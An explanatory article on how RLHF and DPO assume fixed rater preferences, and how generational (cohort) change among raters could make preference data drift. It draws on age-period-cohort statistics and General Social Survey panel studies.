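# Generational Change in Human Judgments and AI Training on Human Preferences

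## How preference-based training works and what it assumes about its judges

Preference-based training is a family of methods for shaping how an AI language model answers. People compare two or more answers to the same question and pick the one they like better. Developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people picked. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use these methods where there is no correct answer to check against. A program can check a sum or run code, but tone, level of detail and the handling of a moral question are matters of human judgment. The people who judge the answers are called raters, and the records of their choices are called preference data.

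The choice of raters can change which model ranks first. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to pairs of anonymous chatbots and choose between them. A model from the French company Mistral ranked first in the US and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among people aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older raters. Across the 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Tuning a model on the younger group's choices would make it less appealing to the older group. If these preferences depend on year of birth and persist through life, the choices developers record today will match the population's preferences less and less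 over the decades.

The evidence for an age gap is mixed, though, and age seems to matter for some judgments and hardly at all for others. Ranks can exaggerate the gap, since many of the models in that study scored so close together that a small difference in liking moves a model several places. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranked models by how persuasive people found them, and every age group's ranking was close to the overall one. Agreement was 0.98 for people aged 18 to 30 and 0.93 for those aged 61 to 70, and it dropped to 0.78 only among the 58 raters over 70. People aged 40 and under made up 54% of the raters, so the overall ranking gave more weight to their judgments. *HumT DumT* (2025), which measured how human-like an answer's tone is, found no significant difference by age in how much raters liked a human-like tone.

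### From paired answers to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in detail for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came out shortly before ChatGPT. The procedure starts with prompts, the questions and instructions that people send to a model. Most came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. For the first version, contractors wrote the prompts because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the older models. The contractors, about 40 of them, also wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the existing model GPT-3 to imitate these. The resulting model was the starting point for the rest of the procedure, and it is the reference model in the mathematics below.

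Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 paired choices, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed about 73% of the time.

From these choices the team trained a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The number means nothing by itself. What counts is the gap between the numbers for two answers, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, turns that gap into a probability:

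p(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the hidden score of answer a to a given prompt. Two answers with equal scores are each preferred with a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scored answer's probability to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is close to zero when the winner scores well above the loser and grows as the loser's score rises above the winner's.

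In the last step the language model answers some 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm nudges the language model toward higher scores. The reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones raters saw, so a language model that chased the score without restraint would drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for straying:

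maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β is the weight given to that divergence.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn that equation around and it expresses the score through the two language models: r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same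 prompt, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a penalty that involves nothing but the two language models and the recorded choices:

−log sigmoid(β · log[π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β · log[π(loser) / π_ref(loser)])

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest updates on pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. It simplifies the training procedure but keeps the Bradley-Terry rule, so it omits whatever that rule omits.

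### Where time is missing

The score r depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the date of the judgment or the rater's year of birth. Rafailov and colleagues explicitly assume "a static dataset of comparisons" that all come from one fixed pattern of preference. If a rater in 2023 and a rater in 2033 disagree about a pair of answers, the formula treats the disagreement as noise around one true score, just as it would if they had judged the pair on the same afternoon. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, criticize DPO and related methods for this and propose a version of Bradley-Terry in which the score also depends on time.

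Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and concluded that the field often treats human preferences as stable, universal and objective without much argument. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the preferences assumed as "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial", meaning that they never change, cover every possible choice, do not depend on the situation, and are not shaped by other people. The first and last assumptions matter most for generational change, because a generation picks up many of its standards from the people around it. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, that preferences drift both during and after labelling, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

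The harm this assumption does depends on how developers use the data. A company that collected new comparisons every few months and discarded the old ones could tolerate a static formula, because each fit would reflect preferences at the time of collection. The assumption causes problems when developers keep using old data for years, or when new data come from raters who do not resemble the people the model serves.

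### Four things that can change

Suppose a developer compares preference data from 2023 and 2033 and finds that the winning answers have become shorter and blunter. A change in people's taste is only one of at least four possible explanations.

People may be asking for different things. Of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and only 8.4% were chat. If most had come from people confiding in a chatbot about their day, the same raters would have rewarded a different style of answer. Researchers also change the topics they set. For PRISM, a dataset from 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers to prompts they wrote themselves. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought 530 of them back in 2025 and added emotional wellbeing as a conversation topic.

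A change in preference data may reflect a change in the answers raters were shown. Raters can choose only among those answers, and the range can be narrow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 15,000 people in five countries with the output of 21 language models on everyday prompts. The models leaned so consistently toward secular and individualist answers that their English output matched the value preferences of only 41% of people. Four answers drawn from a model in the usual way included at least one with a traditional leaning just 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. A generation could therefore come to want something that no current model offers, and its preference data would not show it. Newer models also write differently, so raters who pick the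 new style may be applying the same taste as before to better answers.

The mix of raters may have changed because a developer switched recruitment platforms or hired in other countries, or because the make-up of the population the raters come from changed. Son and colleagues name changes in respondents' demographics as one cause of shifting preferences.

Or the raters' own standards may have changed, which is what most people would mean by a change of taste. The returning PRISM participants offer an early look at this. Between 2023 and 2025 the share who used a language model daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their wishes. This suggests that two years of heavier use does not rewrite what adults say they want. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because people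 who see their own words again may be inclined to stand by them, and because a stated wish is a different thing from a choice between two answers. (A single rater can also answer the same question differently on two occasions with no change of standard at all.)

*Preference drift* is any change over time in the preferences behind the data, whatever the cause, including a new mix of raters or new standards. Changes in the prompts or answers don't count, although they can have the same effect on the data. A *birth cohort* is a group of people born in the same span of years, who experience the same events at the same ages. For example, people born between 2010 and 2014 were 7 to 12 years old when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Cohort replacement* is change in a population's average view that happens because older people die and younger ones enter, without anyone changing their mind. *Cohort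 drift* is the resulting change in the judgments a population would give about AI answers. Because this change happens in the population, whether it shows up in a dataset depends on whom the developer hires.

### A ranking that reverses though no one changes their mind

An invented example shows how cohort replacement can affect a reward model. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, A and B. Older raters prefer A 70% of the time, younger raters prefer it 40% of the time, and neither group ever changes its view. If 80% of the raters are old and 20% are young, A wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry score gap is the number whose sigmoid is 0.64, or log(0.64 / 0.36) = +0.58. Both the win rate and the score gap change if the proportions of old and young raters change.

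| Older / younger raters | A wins | Score gap r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 64% | +0.58 |
| 50 / 50 | 55% | +0.20 |
| 20 / 80 | 46% | −0.16 |

The ranking of the two answers reverses once younger raters make up more than two thirds of the pool. A reward model trained on the pool in the first row would still score A higher if it were used when the population resembled the last row, although most people would then prefer B.

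Policy training then enlarges the difference. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to give either answer, the exact solution that underlies DPO makes the tuned model about 315 times as likely to answer A as B when the gap is +0.58, and about five times as likely to answer B as A when the gap is −0.16. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but it has the same tendency to turn a 64% majority among the raters into near-certainty in the model's answers.

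The developer would see no sign of a problem in the fit, because with two answers a single score gap can reproduce any percentage perfectly. The 64% therefore looks like a fact about raters in general, even though it describes neither group. The same three rows could also come from a single afternoon if the developer recruited three different pools of people, or from a population of one age in which everyone came to like A less. A developer who has only pooled preference data, without dates and ages, cannot tell which of these happened.

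The 30-point gap between generations in this example is large for a single pair, and the ranking reverses only because the two groups fall on opposite sides of 50%. If old and young both prefer A, by whatever margins, no change in the mix of judges can put B ahead. Cohort replacement can still shrink or widen the gap between A's and B's scores, which affects how strongly the model favours A.

### Who the raters are

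Hired people still do this work. A passage from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced by the company-policy database ConductAtlas, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its outside data workers. Little is public about who such workers are. Lambert calls data collection the most opaque part of the process and notes that very few openly available models come with the human preference data behind them. Research papers also gave few details. In the 2023 review by Kirk and colleagues, only nine of the 50 papers on large language models described their raters well. Most papers relied on fewer than 100 people, overwhelmingly English speakers in the US aged 25 to 34 with master's degrees.

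The datasets that do report ages show pools with a great many young adults and few older people:

| Raters | Number | Under 35 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors (Ouyang and colleagues) | 19 | 74% | 5% |
| PRISM, 2023 (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,500 | 50% | 20% |
| Community Alignment, 2025 (Zhang and colleagues): US | 672 | 42% | 12% |
| France | 505 | 45% | 8% |
| Italy | 531 | 48% | 9% |
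| Brazil | 703 | 51% | 8% |
| India | 1,192 | 74% | 4% |

The InstructGPT figures come from a voluntary survey that 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered, so the 5% represents one person. None of the 19 was over 64. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model to the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

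Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons that researchers at Meta collected in two waves in 2025, shows why the age imbalance persists even when a team tries to correct it. Zhang and colleagues gave their supplier target proportions for age and ran the second wave partly to fill gaps in the first. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them over live video calls, and many finished late or not at all. The team then selected smaller, better-balanced subsets, which raised the share of over-55s from 12% to 18% in the US and from 8% to 17% in France. They also aimed to match each country's AI users rather than its whole population. That is reasonable for a product, but it ties the data to the people who were using AI in 2025. Petrova and colleagues instead recruited separately within three age bands, which made it possible to detect an age difference.

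Because their raters are young, most of these datasets over-represent the cohorts that will still be alive in 2060. If those raters keep their present tastes for life, the data may match the future population better than today's. If their tastes become like those of today's 60-year-olds as they age, the data will misrepresent the population both now and later.

None of these pools includes anyone who grew up with chatbots from early childhood. The youngest raters were 18, and a person who turned 18 in 2025 was already about 15 when ChatGPT came out. Growing up with AI may give people different standards for judging its answers, and so cause cohort drift, but this is a hypothesis that no age gap among today's raters can establish. For it to be true, people who grow up with AI would have to judge differently from earlier cohorts at the same age, continue to do so as they get older, and do so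 because of AI rather than something else about their times.

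## Telling generational change apart from ageing and passing events

Petrova and colleagues found that younger and older raters prefer different chatbots. The difference may come from how old the raters are (an age effect) or from when they were born (a cohort effect). If the survey is repeated later, events in the intervening years may also have changed people of every age (a period effect).

Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, use vocabulary to illustrate age, period and cohort effects. People learn words as they grow up and may lose some in old age as their thinking slows, which is an age effect. Radio, television and the internet drew people of all ages away from reading, which is a period effect. Later cohorts also spent more years in education, which is a cohort effect and probably the main reason vocabulary scores changed over the twentieth century. Birth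 year is only a stand-in for schooling, which taught people the words.

### Why a generation might keep what it learned early

In his 1927 essay *The Sociological Problem of Generations*, the sociologist Karl Mannheim imagined a society in which one generation lived forever and none followed it. Its members would have to learn to forget, he argued, because people fit each new experience into a framework built from earlier ones. Young people encounter the culture without that framework, in what Mannheim called "fresh contact". Their early impressions settle into a "natural view of the world", and they interpret later experiences as confirming or contradicting it. Even people who spend their lives rejecting their childhood views are still responding to them.

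The demographer Norman Ryder, in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965), based a way of studying social change on a similar idea. New cohorts, he wrote, "do not cause change; they permit it." An event can set cohorts apart only if it affects people differently depending on their age and the difference lasts. Americans who came of age in the Depression of the 1930s and then fought in the Second World War are a standard example. The reference work *Historical Statistics of the United States* includes the arrival of television among the events that seem to have had a lifelong effect on people who were coming of age at the time.

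Mannheim thought people needed more than a shared birth year to form a generation. Around 1800, the upheavals of the day hardly touched young peasants in remote parts of Germany, so he did not count them as part of the same "actual generation" as young people in the towns. People who do live through the same events can also react in opposite ways, as the romantic conservatives and the liberal rationalists of that period did. Older people pick up attitudes from the young too, especially when society is changing fast. These points rest on theory and historical examples, and researchers still have to measure case by case whether a particular taste lasts for life.

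### Why a steady trend has no unique explanation

Birth year equals survey year minus age, so any two of these numbers determine the third. Researchers therefore cannot compare people from different birth cohorts who are the same age in the same year.

Suppose that age, survey year and birth year each add a constant number of points per year to a person's score on some question:

y = αa + πp + γc

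Here a is age, p is survey year, c is birth year, and α, π and γ are the points that one more year of each adds. Because p = a + c, the formula becomes:

y = αa + π(a + c) + γc = (α + π)a + (π + γ)c

A repeated survey can therefore reveal α + π and π + γ, but not the three separate slopes, because adding any number v to α and γ and subtracting it from π leaves both sums unchanged. Fosse (2023), in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, interprets α + π as the change in a cohort's score as its members get a year older and live through another calendar year, and π + γ as the difference between people of a given age now and people who were that age a year ago. A single survey reveals only γ − α, the gap between older and younger people when it is taken.

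As an invented example, suppose researchers ask people how much they like blunt advice, on a scale from 0 to 100, and get these averages:

| Age | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Each row rises by 10 points a decade, so π + γ is 1 point a year. A cohort runs down the diagonal. People born in 1980 score 40 at ages 20, 30 and 40, so α + π is zero.

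Several different sets of slopes (α, π, γ) fit these scores exactly. The most obvious is (0, 0, 1), a pure cohort effect, in which people born each year like blunt advice one point more than those born the year before, and no one ever changes. The score is then birth year minus 1940. With slopes of (−1, 1, 0), liking for blunt advice rises by a point a year across society and falls by a point a year as each person ages, while birth year makes no difference. The score is then survey year minus age minus 1940, which is the same number. Mixtures such as (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) also fit perfectly, as does (1, −1, 2). Fosse and Winship (2019) point out in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* that the ambiguity would remain even in an infinitely large sample.

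The two readings even give the same forecast for 2030, as long as every trend continues. They part company when a trend stops:

| Age in 2030 | All trends continue (either reading) | Period reading, and the rise stopped in 2020 | Cohort reading, and the rise stopped with people born in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

In the period case, the averages stay at their 2020 levels once the rise stops, but each person starts to like bluntness less because nothing offsets the effect of ageing any more. A developer's preference data from 2020 would then stop describing the people who supplied them. In the cohort case, each person's liking for bluntness stays the same, but the population average keeps rising for decades as people born in 2000 or later replace those born earlier. The 2020 data would still describe the people who supplied them,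 but not the population.

The ambiguity affects only linear trends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that bends and jumps are still visible. If scores at every age leapt between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off, no combination of steady change with age and steady change across cohorts could produce that pattern. A bend in the cohort pattern is harder to interpret. If scores turned upward for people born after 2010, analysts could tell that the cohort trend had changed direction or pace, but not whether it had gone from flat to rising or from falling to flat. The finding would still be useful, because a bend at the right birth year is one of the few traces that growing up with AI could leave in ordinary survey data.

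### What the statistical remedies assume

The most common remedy is to leave out one of the variables, often without saying so. In the invented survey, leaving out age gives the cohort reading and leaving out birth year gives the period reading, so the analyst's choice of variable determines the conclusion. Other methods pick the combination of slopes closest to zero, which here would be (−1/3, 1/3, 2/3). Fosse and Winship see no reason to expect this rule to find the true effects.

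A more elaborate and very popular remedy is the hierarchical age-period-cohort model, which Yang and Land introduced in 2006. It represents the effect of age as a smooth curve, and the effects of periods and cohorts as random departures from that curve, scattered around zero. Because it treats age differently from periods and cohorts, the model yields a single answer, and its inventors said it "completely avoids" the identification problem.

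Bell and Jones (2017), in *The hierarchical age–period–cohort model*, explain where that single answer comes from. The fitting procedure keeps the random departures as small as it can but does not penalise a slope in age. Most surveys cover far more birth years than survey years. One study of obesity in the United States covered 26 years of surveys but 95 years of births. Over those spans, a slope of one point a year produces departures of up to 13 points across survey years and up to 47.5 points across birth years. The procedure therefore tends to turn a true cohort trend into a period trend plus an opposite age trend, which in the invented survey means turning (0, 0, 1) into (−1, 1, 0).

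To test this, Bell and Jones simulated two datasets from the same process, which had a trend across survey years but none across cohorts. The first resembled an ordinary survey of people aged 20 to 60, interviewed between 1990 and 2010. The second followed people born between 1930 and 1965 from age 20 to 60, so it covered more survey years than birth years. The model correctly assigned the trend to survey years in the first dataset but wrongly assigned it to cohorts in the second, even though Bell and Jones had started the fitting procedure at the true values. They then reproduced the obesity study's results with the full data, but not with samples that each covered only ten birth years.

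In *Clarifying hierarchical age-period-cohort models* (2015), defenders of the method reply that it works when its assumptions hold, and that a careful analyst would see from simple plots and measures of fit when they do not. They have also argued that exactly straight trends do not occur in real life. Bell and Jones answer that a roughly straight trend is enough to mislead the model. The critics have the stronger argument, because measures of fit cannot distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. The problem would be worse in a survey of adults' attitudes to chatbots that began in 2022. It would cover only a handful of survey years but more than 60 birth years, so the model would strongly favour period effects whatever the true cause.

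Fosse and Winship suggest working out what follows from assumptions that analysts are willing to defend, rather than seeking a single answer. In the invented survey, α + π = 0 and π + γ = 1, so γ = 1 + α. If ageing does not reduce the taste for bluntness (α ≥ 0), the cohort slope γ must be at least 1. If period effects have not reduced it either (π ≥ 0), the only solution is α = 0, π = 0 and γ = 1. If ageing could add or subtract up to half a point a year, the cohort slope lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

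The method can produce narrow ranges when analysts have good outside knowledge. For murder rates in the United States, Fosse and Winship assumed that the effect of age rises through adolescence and falls after young adulthood, and that the period effect did not fall during the crack epidemic of the late 1980s. Together with the bends in the data, these assumptions nearly determined all three effects. Nobody has comparable knowledge about preferences for AI answers. Chatbots have not existed long enough for anyone to observe how people's preferences for warm or blunt ones change between the ages of 20 and 60, so analysts would have to borrow assumptions from research on other tastes.

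Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model*, think the search for a separate cohort slope rests on a mistake. Following Ryder, they say that an event sets cohorts apart only if it affects people of different ages differently. They therefore define a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period, which is what remains in the table after subtracting the general age pattern and the general change over time.

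Suppose the 20-year-olds of 2020 had scored 75 instead of 60, with everything else in the table unchanged. The extra 15 points would be an interaction, because the other age groups did not share them. Luo and Hodges first test whether the table contains any interactions. They then test each cohort's diagonal, and finally test whether a cohort's deviation grows, fades or stays constant as its members get older. Older methods assumed that it stays constant.

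Luo and Hodges's model needs no arbitrary constraint, but it tests only whether change over time differs between age groups. In the original table every age group rises by the same 10 points a decade, so there is no interaction between age and period, and the model would report no cohort effect. Yet a pure cohort effect, with one cohort steadily replacing another, can produce exactly those numbers. The model cannot detect this kind of change and is better suited to an event that affects some ages more than others.

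### AI met people at different stages of life

ChatGPT became available to people of all ages in the same month, so its arrival was a period event. If it increased everyone's liking for long, polite answers by the same amount, Luo and Hodges would find no cohort effect, however large the increase. But some people first used it while learning to read, others while choosing a career, and others after 40 years of judging advice from colleagues and books. Mannheim's argument implies that the children would be affected most, because they had the fewest earlier experiences to compare it with. Adults who use AI all day at work could instead change more than children who use it once a week.

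Suppose that in 2035 raters in their twenties are more willing than older raters to accept an answer without a source. One survey that year could not show which of three effects is responsible. If it is an age effect, people in their twenties have always been like that, and these raters will become more demanding as they get older. If it is a cohort effect, the same people will still accept unsourced answers in 2055, when they are in their forties. If it is a passing effect of the 2030s that is strongest among the young, it will fade as circumstances change.

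AI also keeps changing, unlike a war or a depression that ends. A child who started with the chatbots of 2023 and a child who starts with those of 2030 will grow up with very different systems. If the systems change gradually, they may produce a smooth trend that researchers cannot divide between period and cohort effects by arithmetic.

Like Mannheim's peasants, people can share a birth year with others without sharing their experiences. Two people born in 2015 may differ more in their experience of AI than either does from someone born in 2005, but a survey that records only birth year will average them together. If early use makes some children trusting and others suspicious, their cohort's average may not change, even though AI affected both groups.

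### Data that could isolate an effect of growing up with AI

Repeated cross-sections, surveys that put the same questions to a fresh sample each time, show whether the 20-year-olds of 2035 judge differently from the 20-year-olds of 2025. For preference data, researchers would need to keep some prompts and pairs of answers the same in every round, or they could mistake a change in the models for a change in the people. Even then, raters in 2035 may find a 2025 answer old-fashioned because they are used to newer ones. Comparing people of the same age in different years measures the period and cohort effects together (π + γ), so a difference could still come from the period in which the raters were surveyed rather than from their childhoods.

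Panels follow the same people over time, so unlike repeated cross-sections, they show whether individuals change their minds. They can therefore show whether a shift in the average comes from people changing their views or from new cohorts replacing older ones. A panel of a single cohort measures α + π, so it cannot separate the effect of ageing from that of the period. A panel of several cohorts, started at different ages, gives both sums but still not the three separate slopes.

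Panels are the natural way to test whether an early difference lasts, but they take many years. Someone who was 7 when ChatGPT came out will turn 18 in 2033 and 30 in 2045. Luo and Hodges warn against inferring a trend for a cohort observed at only one or two ages, and for many years this will apply to everyone who grew up with chatbots. The two rounds of PRISM cannot show whether early differences last, because the participants were adults and the rounds were only two years apart.

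The most informative comparison would be between places or schools that adopted AI at different times. Children in two districts can have the same age, survey year and birth year but have started using AI at different ages. The formula can include this difference as a term δe, where e is a person's years of AI use before the age of 12. Because e varies among people with the same a, p and c, researchers can estimate δ without first separating the other three slopes.

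Suppose a northern district gives pupils an AI tutor in 2024 and a southern one in 2028. Children born in 2018 start using it at 6 in the north and at 10 in the south. In 2036, when they are 18, they rate the same pairs of answers, and the northern group scores 7 points higher on willingness to accept unsourced claims. The districts may have differed anyway, so researchers also test people who left school in 2023, before either district had the tutor, and find the north 4 points higher. The remaining 3 points are the estimated effect of starting four years earlier. Testing the same people again at 30 and 40 would show whether the difference lasts.

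The estimate assumes that the gap between the districts would otherwise have stayed at 4 points. This could easily be wrong, because schools that adopt technology early often have more money or different teachers, and those things change too. Choosing the early schools by lottery would largely solve this problem. Use at home is harder to deal with. If southern children had chatbots on their phones from the age of 6, the comparison would measure the effect of a school tutor on children who were already growing up with AI, and the estimate could be near zero even if AI had changed the whole cohort. It could also be near zero if northern children passed their new standards on to friends in the south. Staggered adoption can therefore show that earlier exposure matters, but it cannot measure a change that reached both districts together.

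## What long-running surveys show about how attitudes change

Nobody who grew up with chatbots has reached middle age yet, but sociologists have half a century of survey data on other changes in opinion. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) gives the example of interracial marriage. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against it. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American opinion since 1972, dropped the question. Either many people changed their minds, or the change came through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. A developer who goes back to the same raters every few years would see people changing their minds but miss cohort replacement.

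Researchers can use repeated surveys to split a change in opinion into change within birth groups and replacement of older groups by younger ones, even though the surveys cannot separate the effects of age, period and cohort. In an invented example, 30% of people born before 1950 and 50% of those born later support a policy in 1990, when the earlier-born make up 60% of adults. By 2010, support has risen by 5 points in each group, and the earlier-born make up only 30% of adults. National support rises from 38% to 49%. Five of those 11 points come from change within the groups, which could be due to ageing or period effects. The other six come from replacement, because the later-born group's share of adults grew by 30 points and its support is 20 points higher.

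Cohort replacement explains a large part of the change in attitudes. In *Is There Real Opinion Change?*, Smith reports that James Davis, Smith's co-director at the GSS, fitted cohort replacement models to 39 GSS questions for 1972 to 1989 and found that turnover shifted opinion by an average of 13 percentage points. Smith also examined 137 GSS trends. About a third were flat, while those with a steady trend moved by an average of 1.1 points a year, or about 19 points over 17 years. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so dividing one by the other gives only a rough idea of replacement's share. Later cohorts had also spent more years in school, and Smith treats turnover and schooling as parts of one explanation.

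Older people's attitudes do change, though. According to Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*, the sociologists Nicholas Danigelis, Stephen Cutler and Melissa Hardy analysed GSS answers from 46,510 Americans between 1972 and 2004 and found more change toward liberal than conservative attitudes as people aged. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) notes exceptions: on premarital sex and divorce, both old and young had become more conservative. Older Americans also started out so much more conservative than people under 40 that they were still not liberal as a group. A cohort can therefore move in the same direction as the rest of society without catching up with younger cohorts. But the GSS interviewed different people each time in those years, so its data show only how a cohort's average changed, and that average could also change because people with certain views died earlier.

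### Two models of a person who answers the same question three times

Between 2006 and 2014 the GSS also ran three overlapping panels, interviewing the adults in each one three times, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey studied 183 measures of attitudes, beliefs and habits in these panels, from views on free speech to churchgoing, and compared two models of how a person arrives at an answer.

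In the *active updating* model, people start from their previous answer and adjust it in the light of whatever has happened since:

y_t = y_(t−1) + v_t

In the *settled dispositions* model, people have a fixed tendency that they acquired before the survey began, and each answer departs from it only temporarily:

y_t = U + v_t

Here y_t is a person's answer in wave t (a wave is one round of interviews), U is the fixed tendency, and v_t is whatever is new in that wave, including passing moods and misread questions. Suppose someone gets to know several working mothers and becomes more favourable to mothers having jobs. In the first model, the person's next answer starts from this new view, while in the second, the person returns to the old view within one or two interviews. In either model v_t can be any size, so people with settled dispositions may still give very different answers from one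 interview to the next.

The two models differ in what they predict for the third answer. If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third and the first adds nothing. If people have settled dispositions, the first and second answers are equally good evidence of U, and the best guess is their average. Kiley and Vaisey combine both possibilities in one equation:

expected y₃ = k + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

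The constant k sets the general level. β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and is zero if people answer at random. φ is the second answer's share of that predictive weight, and the first answer gets the rest. A value of 0.5 means that both count equally, as they should if dispositions are settled, and φ rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more important. For each question, Kiley and Vaisey checked whether letting φ vary, rather than fixing it at 0.5, improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

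One of the abortion questions illustrates what φ measures. In all three waves, 2,259 people said whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first wave and the second. About half of these, or 129, would give their new answer again in the third wave if all the changes were temporary, and nearly all would if the changes were lasting. The actual number was 147. The question's φ was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the items.

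Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of the 183 items, about 40%. Most of the rest had values of φ only slightly above 0.5. They estimate lasting change by counting the switchers in excess of the expected half (18 people on the abortion question). By this estimate, the share of the sample that made a lasting change was less than 1% on most items and below 5% on every item.

This method undercounts lasting change by about half. It expects half of all 257 switchers to switch back, but those 257 include the people who changed for good. If x people changed for good and half of the others kept their new answer by chance, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, which gives x = 37, or 1.6% of the sample. The same correction would double the other percentages, but lasting change would still be rare over a few years, and much rarer than answers that switch back and forth.

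### Where adults did change their minds

Of the 108 items with some evidence of updating, 22 showed a consistent difference by age. In most of these, people aged 30 or under made more lasting changes than older people. The evidence of updating disappeared entirely after age 30 on whether most people can be trusted, whether doctors should be allowed to let terminal patients die, and whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. On eight items, older people were more likely to change their views. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because older people were now facing that question themselves. The remaining 86 items had no clear age pattern. The idea that people are impressionable until about 30 and fixed afterwards therefore describes a minority of the items, though trust is among them.

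Gay rights was the clearest exception to stability. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed updating, in years when President Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed gay marriage and some leading Republicans began to follow. Support for legal marijuana was also rising at the time, but the panels contain only weak evidence that individuals changed their minds about it, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute that trend mainly to cohort replacement. They suggest that an issue has to become very prominent before many adults revise their views on it, and that only a few issues can be that prominent at once.

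Changes in habits that involve other people or physical objects were also more durable than changes in private opinions. Someone who starts going to church or to a bar makes friends there, which helps keep the habit going. People who switched political parties were more likely to keep the change than people who moved along the liberal-conservative scale.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested the same items with a method that fits all three answers, not just the last. They also analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 datasets from the 183 items. The settled model fitted best in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three items favoured updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun item is a useful check on the method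 because people who buy a gun have it until they get rid of it, so changes in ownership should persist. The second analysis shows that the result holds under different statistical assumptions, but it is not an independent replication because it uses the same people and questions.

### Why four years may be too short

The panel design makes lasting change hard to see. When everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, the constant k absorbs the shift and φ does not change. This is one reason the panels do not contradict Danigelis and colleagues, who measured that kind of movement. A cohort that became more liberal by half a point a year would move 16 points between 1972 and 2004, but only two points during a four-year panel, which is difficult to tell from chance.

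Errors in people's answers also pull φ towards 0.5, because they make the second answer a less reliable guide to where the person now stands. An invented population shows how strong this effect can be. Nobody in it has a settled disposition, and every change lasts. Let the variance of people's true views in the first wave be 1, the variance of the lasting changes between waves be c, and the variance of the error in each answer be s. The weights that best predict the third answer then give

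φ = (c + s + cs) / (c + 2s + cs)

With no error (s = 0), φ is 1, as it should be. With s = 0.5, a plausible amount of error for a survey question, and c = 0.1, φ falls to 0.57, which is in the range where Kiley and Vaisey found most of their items. If such changes continued independently every two years, after 20 years they would add as much variation as there was between people at the start. A φ just above 0.5 therefore rules out rapid change but is compatible with a good deal of change over a lifetime.

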